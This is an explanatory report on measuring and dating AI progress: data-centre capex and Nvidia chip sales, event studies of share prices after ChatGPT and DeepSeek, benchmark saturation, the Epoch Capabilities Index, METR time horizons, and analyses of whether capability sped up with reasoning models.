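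Klein also noted that business investment in software has stayed on its earlier trend. Software is a rough control series, since interest rates and the economy affect it too. Its steady growth suggests that something specific to computing hardware drove the boom, although companies may have paid for some of the hardware by spending less on software than they otherwise would have.

The spending is also unusually concentrated. The four companies and Oracle accounted for 13 per cent of capex by the large American firms in the S&P 500 in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

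ChatGPT may have caused the slope change, but the timing fits GPT-4 or a new generation of chips equally well. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch and that quarterly capex had "ballooned". The delay of about a year between the launch and the slope change is consistent with ChatGPT being the cause, since a company needs time to approve, finance and build a data centre.

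### AI chips

The trend in chip sales changed earlier than the trend in capex. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and Epoch AI estimates its sales by quarter. The table shows total sales across all of Nvidia's AI chips, first by number and then by computing power, which Epoch AI measures in units of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023.

| Quarter | Chips sold (thousands) | Computing power (thousands of H100s) |
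|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226 | 71 |
| Q3 2022 | 221 | 74 |
| Q4 2022 | 174 | 77 |
| Q1 2023 | 152 | 92 |
| Q2 2023 | 274 | 212 |
| Q3 2023 | 400 | 343 |
| Q4 2023 | 466 | 450 |

The amount of computing power sold more than doubled in the second quarter of 2023, four to seven months after ChatGPT's release. The timing of this jump is slightly uncertain because Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI had to interpolate between them.

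A good part of the increase came from a new chip, Nvidia's H100, which did roughly three times the work of the older A100. Nvidia had begun to ship it before ChatGPT appeared, with about 6,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2022. Computing power sold grew 5.8-fold between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, but the number of chips sold grew only 2.7-fold. The remaining factor of 2.2 came from the switch to more powerful chips, much of which would have happened anyway. The number of chips sold is therefore better evidence of new demand. It was falling until early 2023 and then tripled in three quarters.

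Growth slowed after that burst. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an Epoch AI analysis covering all the main chip designers, Juniewicz and You (2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's own AI chips then doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than four times the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023.

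The series therefore contains a large upward jump in the second and third quarters of 2023. It is unclear whether the slope also changed lastingly, because Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 and provide only a few quarters of earlier trend. Nvidia's data centre revenue, which can be traced further back, grew from $6.7 billion to $15.0 billion over the two financial years to January 2023, or about 50 per cent a year. It then more than tripled to $47.5 billion the next year and rose to $115.3 billion in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI. Revenue growth thus accelerated sharply in 2023, though it has slowed since.

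Capex shifted toward AI chips before total capex rose. Chip sales tripled in a year when the four largest buyers' capex fell. Companies could buy far more AI chips by spending less on ordinary servers and warehouses. Nvidia's extra revenue that year, about $32 billion, was less than a quarter of the four companies' capex, and other companies bought some of the chips.

### How an event study works

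Share prices respond much faster than budgets, so they can date a change in investors' expectations to within days. But they measure something different from the other series, since Nvidia receives no money when one investor buys its shares from another.

The usual method is the event study, which estimates how much of a price change an event can account for. Unlike *segmented regression*, which projects a series from its own past, an event study also uses the rest of the market's movements on the same days. *The Price of Permission* (2026) follows a typical procedure.

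The analyst begins with a period well before the event, in this case from 250 to 30 trading days earlier, and fits a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds to market moves. The 30-day gap keeps leaks and rumours about the event out of the estimate. The analyst then applies the line to the days around the event to get the expected return on each day. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the chosen days.

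Suppose α is 0.1 per cent and β is 1.5, and the event happens on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.6% | +3.1% | +1.5% |
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.5% | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| 2 | +0.6% | +1.0% | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| Sum | | +2.1% | +4.3% | +2.2% |

The share gained 4.3 per cent, but the market's movements and the share's usual drift account for almost half of that, leaving a cumulative abnormal return of 2.2 per cent. If abnormal returns on this share normally vary by about 2 percentage points a day, their sum over three days varies by about 3.5 points (2 × √3), so a result of 2.2 could easily be chance. Researchers therefore combine results from many firms.

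The expected return can be set in other ways. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) tried the share's own average return over the past year and a model that adds factors such as firm size and profitability. All these methods assume that prices reflect news quickly and that nothing else important happened to the same firms on those days. They also miss any effect on the market as a whole. If ChatGPT had raised every share by 5 per cent, the market return would have absorbed the entire effect.

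### Share prices after ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied ChatGPT's release by comparing companies. They used one of OpenAI's models to classify 19,265 work tasks by whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time they take without loss of quality. They combined these classifications with data on who works where, taken from millions of public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, to score how exposed each listed American company's workforce was to such tools. They then constructed a hypothetical portfolio by buying shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and betting against the least exposed fifth.

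In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the exposed companies beat the others by more than 0.4 percentage points a day, after adjusting for the market. A later version of the study puts the total for those two weeks at 5 per cent. Comparing companies only with others in the same industry gave a similar daily gap. In the 2024 version, the effect was stronger for companies with more data of their own. Some industries, including finance and transport, lost value overall, but within finance the more exposed companies did much better than the less exposed.

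The timing makes it harder to attribute the gap to ChatGPT. The gap kept widening for several weeks and exceeded 9 per cent by the end of March 2023. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggested that investors needed time to work out what ChatGPT meant, which is plausible given how quietly OpenAI released it. But a longer window also includes more unrelated news. On the day of the release, Jerome Powell, the chair of the American central bank, indicated that interest rate rises could soon slow, and the S&P 500 gained about 3 per cent. The exposed companies tended to have few physical assets and high valuations relative to their assets. Such companies are often especially sensitive to interest rates, and a market adjustment removes only part of that sensitivity. Comparing companies within industries helps, but all the companies still share one event date.

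Studying several dates is one way around this problem. *A trillion dollars race* examined companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023 and found significant abnormal returns, with consistent gains for information technology companies. But the companies chose when to mention ChatGPT, and may have chosen times when they had other good news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) instead used 29 releases of leading models and found that the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive in the days around those releases. Unrelated economic news is unlikely to coincide with all 29.

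These results make it likely that ChatGPT changed how investors valued some companies well before those companies changed their spending. Because the method compares firms with one another, it provides little evidence about whether the stock market as a whole began a new trend.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had apparently produced a strong model cheaply, and investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips than expected. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5 per cent that day. If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the market, its expected return was around −3 per cent, which leaves an abnormal return of about −14 per cent. The true abnormal fall is probably a little larger, because Nvidia is in the index and its own fall lowered the market return.

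An event study that used the release date would have missed all this. American markets were closed on 20 January for a public holiday, and 27 January was the fifth trading day after that, outside a three-day window. The window would have included 21 January, when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists both 20 January and 27 January as events. Using the later date is reasonable, but it stands out only because prices moved, so it needs the stricter test for searched dates.

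Investors soon changed their minds. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion on 9 July 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Its data centre revenue for the first three quarters of that financial year was $131.4 billion, more than in the whole previous year. The large technology companies also raised their capital spending.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

A longer fall began in October 2026. At the end of September, Peck (2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*) had reported that investors were worried that spending on AI far exceeded the money coming in. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chipmakers had lost a quarter of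 its value over October and November.

Spending plans hardly changed while chip shares fell in October. The four companies' total guidance for 2026 went from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion at the end of October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by the same amount, but Fitzgerald reported that this was because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity.

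Contracts make such plans hard to reverse. By Bloomberg's count, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years. A company with a half-built data centre has to keep paying for it or write off what it has already spent. Investors can sell their shares in seconds, so AI share prices can fall by a quarter in two months while construction continues at the same pace.

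The companies' October guidance is little evidence of how they will respond to the sharp fall on 5 November, because it came out before the fall and they had already spent more than $515 billion of the year's total by then. Any effect of the sell-off on capex is more likely to appear in their plans for 2027 and later. The companies also have less room to ignore investors than they did in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the five companies' capex was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once that happens, they have to draw on savings or raise outside money, and lower share prices and nervous lenders make raising money more expensive.

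## How is AI capability turned into a trend line?

AI capability has no unit that means much the same from one year to the next, as money and searches do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of it right and some of it wrong. According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to approach full marks within one to three years, and the benchmark then no longer registers further progress.

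The table gives scores on three mathematics benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's data. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice papers for a hard American school competition, and FrontierMath contains problems that mathematicians wrote to be very difficult. A dash means the data have no score.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
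| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

How fast AI appears to progress in mathematics depends largely on the difficulty of the questions in the benchmark. On GSM8K alone, progress appears to have almost stopped in March 2023, while scores on OTIS Mock AIME stayed near the bottom of the scale for more than a year after that and then rose sharply.

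*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 text benchmarks with the margin of error in their scores. On 29 of them, the gap was so small that the benchmark could barely separate the leading models. This was true of 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks had secret questions. Not all of the 29 are solved, because the count includes benchmarks on which the top five models have similarly low scores.

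### Item response theory and the ECI

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers in different years. One solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of every candidate and the difficulty of every question together. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds on an item is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, large positive numbers come close to 100 per cent and large negative ones come close to 0. A model therefore has a 50 per cent chance of getting an item right when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. The slope, a, sets how sharply the item separates models on either side of that point.

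Suppose an easy item has b = 0 and a = 1, and a hard item has b = 3 and a = 2.

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (θ = 1) | 73% | 2% |
| Newer model (θ = 3) | 95% | 50% |

The models are 2 units apart in ability, but their scores differ by 22 points on the easy item and 48 on the hard one.

In practice, the analyst has only the scores and must work backwards from them. The inverse of σ is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 73, 95, 2 and 50 per cent into about 1, 3, −4 and 0. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst can set both by giving the easy item difficulty b = 0 and slope a = 1. The models' abilities are then 1 and 3. On the hard item, the log-odds rise by 4 while ability rises by 2, so the item's slope must be 2. The newer model, with ability 3, has an even chance on the hard item, so the item's difficulty must also be 3.

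Two more models can be compared even though they have no item in common. The early one took only the easy item and scored 27 per cent, which gives it an ability of −1. The recent one took only the hard item and scored 88 per cent. Its log-odds are 2, and dividing by the slope puts it 1 unit above the item's difficulty, at 4. The early and recent models are therefore 5 units apart. They can be compared because the two models in the table took both items, which puts the items on the same scale.

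Scores near 0 or 100 per cent make poor links because one answer can change the log-odds a lot. If the hard item were a benchmark of 100 questions, one fewer correct answer would have lowered the older model's score from 2 to 1 per cent and its log-odds from −3.9 to −4.6.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI treats each benchmark as a single item and a model's score as its chance of success on that item. Epoch AI has also built a mathematics index from individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included, which excludes models with only uninformative results. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force scores to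 rise steadily over time.

### What one ECI point means

Epoch AI sets the final scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between the two models. A score of zero does not mean no ability, so these scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A one-point rise in ECI raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

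In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. That depends on the choice of σ. Lewis (2026) pointed out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores as well and would space the models differently. This probably makes little difference to the overall chart, since replacing each model's ECI with its rank produces a similar one (correlation about 0.97).

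Lewis's more serious objection was that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If new benchmarks differ from old ones in the kind of difficulty they test, the spacing between models will partly reflect the designers' choices. The formula allows for differences in difficulty and slope, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same basic curve.

The ECI also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Two models with the same ECI can therefore be good at different things. Scores change slightly when Epoch AI adds data, even for models with no new results, because it estimates all the scores together.

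### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI ability in human working time instead of abstract points. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest is to make a trading program run much faster. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

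Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for every model:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so the chance of success is 50 per cent. This is the formula from item response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

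With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of one hour would then succeed on 94 per cent of four-minute tasks, 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, 15 minutes, would be a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon.

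Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third and had mixed results on the rest.

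The human times also come from people who were new to the task. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

### How accurate are the horizons?

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but METR knows least about how long those tasks take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The upper bound was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tasks.

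Changing the tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Uncertainty about the choice of tasks therefore affects the slope as well as each model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues had argued that the slope is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate, but this reasoning applies to errors that affect all models equally.

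The shape of the fitted curve causes further error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but that the estimate would have dropped to 9 hours if the model had done better and passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length.

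METR also calculated the same model's horizon without the tasks that anyone can read online, and it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR attributed the difference mainly to the model's strong results on a handful of long research problems. A few tasks can therefore change the estimate for a frontier model by hours. Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

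The human times are noisy as well. METR estimated that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the largest ones tend to be too large, so some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. Correcting for this might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Separately, in March 2026 METR fixed a calculation mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, and the fix lowered them by up to 20 per cent.

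The time horizon has now reached a ceiling too. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The last model in its list of updates is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026. Longer tasks would require people to spend days on each attempt. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which estimates a task's difficulty from AI models' results and converts it into human time. Calibrating this conversion still requires some measured human times, which are scarce for long tasks.

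### How the choice of scale can create a jump

Researchers argued about sudden jumps in AI ability before ChatGPT appeared. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These jumps occurred as models grew or used more computing power, rather than at a particular date, but both kinds of jump raise the same measurement problem.

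Suppose a task has ten steps, a model scores only if it gets all ten right, and its chance of success is the same and independent at each step. Its chance of completing the task is then its chance of success on a single step raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

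Success per step rises by 10 percentage points each time. The first gain adds half a point to the score for the whole task, and the last adds 65. On an ordinary chart, the whole-task score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a logarithmic chart, its growth slows, because the score is multiplied by 6.2, then by 4.7, 3.8, 3.2 and 2.9. The improvement therefore looks steady, accelerating or slowing depending on which score the analyst plots and on which scale.

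Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explains most claims of emergence. They rescored arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models had seemed to improve suddenly, giving partial credit according to how close each answer was to the correct one, and the jumps became smooth rises. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities labelled emergent had been scored in one of two ways, neither of which gave credit for near misses. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

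Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, but they considered this an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps because some classification tasks also showed them. Exact-match scoring is also the relevant measure for many purposes. A program that is 90 per cent correct may not run, so a customer could see a real jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill improved steadily. That jump would not be evidence that AI developers had begun to make faster progress.

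The time horizon is similarly sensitive to reliability. A model that fails at a constant rate of 20, 10, 5 or 2.5 per cent per step has an even chance of completing about 3, 7, 14 or 27 steps in a row. Each halving of the failure rate roughly doubles the horizon, and a model that never failed would have an infinite one. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real models can notice and repair their mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues identified greater reliability as one of the main reasons horizons had grown.

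An ECI chart that rises in a straight line and a horizon chart that curves steeply upwards can therefore describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line conversion from their ability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizon accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation between models. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Lewis used METR's figures to show how much the choice between hours and doublings matters. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. That gain in hours was larger than the gain from all previous AI development, but it was a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 doublings between GPT-2's two-second horizon and Claude Opus 4.5's.

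Each doubling of the time horizon may not require the same amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would therefore show a sudden jump in its time horizon between 2 and 30 minutes.

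METR's published trend doesn't show such a leap because its method assumes a straight line. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities on a suitable scale, the points nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore show accurately how ability on these tasks has grown, even where it poorly estimates the length of task a particular model could complete.

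## When did AI capability speed up, and by how much?

There is no sign that AI models began to improve faster when ChatGPT came out. The best models hardly improved for most of 2023. Progress sped up during 2024, around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Analysts date the change to between April and October 2024, and their estimates of the new pace range from 40 per cent faster to about three times as fast.

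### The frontier around November 2022

ChatGPT did not advance the frontier of AI capability, because it was a version of GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022. The pace of progress could still have changed around the time of ChatGPT's release. Testing this requires scores from before 2023, which the standard ECI leaves out because few benchmark results exist for those years. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI lowered the minimum number of scores for older models from four to three and extended the index back to December 2021. The first six records in the extended index were as follows.

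| Model | Date | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104 | 82–110 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109 | 89–116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110 | 94–127 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 | 118–131 |

Only four records come from before ChatGPT, all within 97 days of each other. A line from the first to the last rises by 55 points a year, so a segmented regression with a break in November 2022 would implausibly show that AI progress slowed sharply. Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG were never released, so counting only released models would leave even fewer records. Epoch AI advised caution with all ECI estimates from before 2023, and they are close to useless for testing whether progress sped up after ChatGPT.

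If capability jumped near ChatGPT's release, the jump came with GPT-4, which scored 7 points higher than GPT-3.5. On METR's original tasks, its time horizon was about five minutes, compared with 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's success cannot have caused this improvement, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT.

GPT-4 then stayed in front for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 by less than a point. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with each model staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. METR's newer tasks also show a standstill in 2023, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November version.

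The frontier rose by about 8 points in the nearly two years from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, which include the whole period when ChatGPT became famous. That is slow by later standards. Frequent changes in the leading model since then don't prove that progress sped up, because several companies releasing models more often would produce the same pattern even at a constant rate of progress.

### A bend in April or a jump in September?

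Epoch AI has measured the acceleration three times, with different data and different assumptions about its shape. In the analysis with data going back to 2021, it fitted a line whose slope could change once and searched for the date that fitted best. It found that the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so progress probably accelerated, but by an uncertain amount. Using the same method on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found that growth became 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

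In a later analysis of scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI sorted models by type instead of searching for the date of a speed-up. It fitted one line to the 10 non-reasoning models that had set records within that group, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.

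The two results are more compatible than their dates suggest. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate. The searched line could bend but could not jump, so to pass smoothly from the lower line to the higher one, it has to bend where the two would cross if the reasoning line were extended backwards. With a 4.7-point gap and slopes that differ by about 7.8 points a year, they cross seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September can therefore look like a bend in the spring, before any reasoning model existed.

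The date recorded for one model's score may also have shifted the bend date found by the search. The earlier analysis lists a single version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132 and a date in May 2024. The later data list two versions, one from May with a score of 127 and one from September with 133. If the earlier analysis assigned the September version's score to May, the frontier would have appeared to speed up about four months too soon, making the fitted bend earlier.

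The slower rates differ because the two series start at different points. The searched line includes the steep and very uncertain climb from Gopher to GPT-3.5, which raises its early slope to 8 points a year. The non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4, an unusually strong model for its time, which makes its slope shallower. The faster rates, 15.5 and 14, are close, and they differ in the expected direction because a line that cannot jump has to climb more steeply to make up the difference.

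### Epoch AI's April 2026 report

Both of those analyses assumed a particular kind of trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, a mathematics index drawn from several competitions and benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI built the last two for this comparison.

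The eight curves are listed roughly from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, y is capability, t is time, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each type of model | It changes with reasoning models, and capability may also jump |
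| Bent line | one bend, or none if the BIC prefers that | It changes once, on a date that the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | It grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at time t₀ |

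On METR's measure, which is already a logarithm, the exponential curve means that the number of doublings per year itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI judged all eight curves by how well they predicted later models, so that a flexible curve could not rank first just by fitting past data closely. It used a method called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024 and recorded how far each curve missed the scores from the following six months. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the lowest root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large misses. Epoch AI chose six months as the main test in advance, but it also measured errors for the next release alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months.

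The choice of data points matters as well. Records have come much more often since 2024, so a fit to records alone gives recent years more weight, and frequent small steps can pass for faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared each series in four ways:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
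- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next

To test whether the top-ranked curve would stay on top, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time in the daily series, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5 per cent of these reruns counted as a close rival. This is a rough check and does not give a formal confidence interval.

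The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. In that fit, reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The main conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. However, on each measure some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

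The three positive results are also not independent, because the ECI already includes mathematics and programming benchmarks and METR's tasks are mostly programming. Cross-validation cannot remove hindsight either. Epoch AI separated the two types of model in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have had that curve among the candidates. The split is still easier to defend than an arbitrary date, because it corresponds to a known change in how developers trained their models.

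### The exception

Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggested that the benchmark's design explained this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If Epoch AI is right, the faster progress on the other measures partly reflects skills that developers chose to train.

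The other possibility is that the test was too weak to find a change. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The first forecasts in its cross-validation start from January 2025, when the reasoning split had only a few months of reasoning models to fit its second line. With so little data, a simple curve has an advantage even if the trend did change. The result is consistent with steady progress on WeirdML V2, but ruling out a break as large as the one in the ECI would take a longer record.

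### How much did reasoning models contribute?

When reasoning models arrived, developers also began to use far more computing power to run their models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI described the division into reasoning and non-reasoning models as a convenient label for several changes that happened within a few months of each other.

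Comparing two DeepSeek models comes close to isolating the effect. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model released less than four weeks earlier. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The 6.6-point gap is roughly a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. It is also close to the 4.7-point jump between the two fitted lines, which suggests that the jump was real. The gain on METR's original tasks was smaller, from 18 minutes to 27, with wide margins of error.

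A one-time jump of that kind does not explain why progress stayed faster afterwards. Non-reasoning models also sped up. The best of them gained 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points over the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year combines a year of almost no progress with a year nearly as fast as the reasoning trend.

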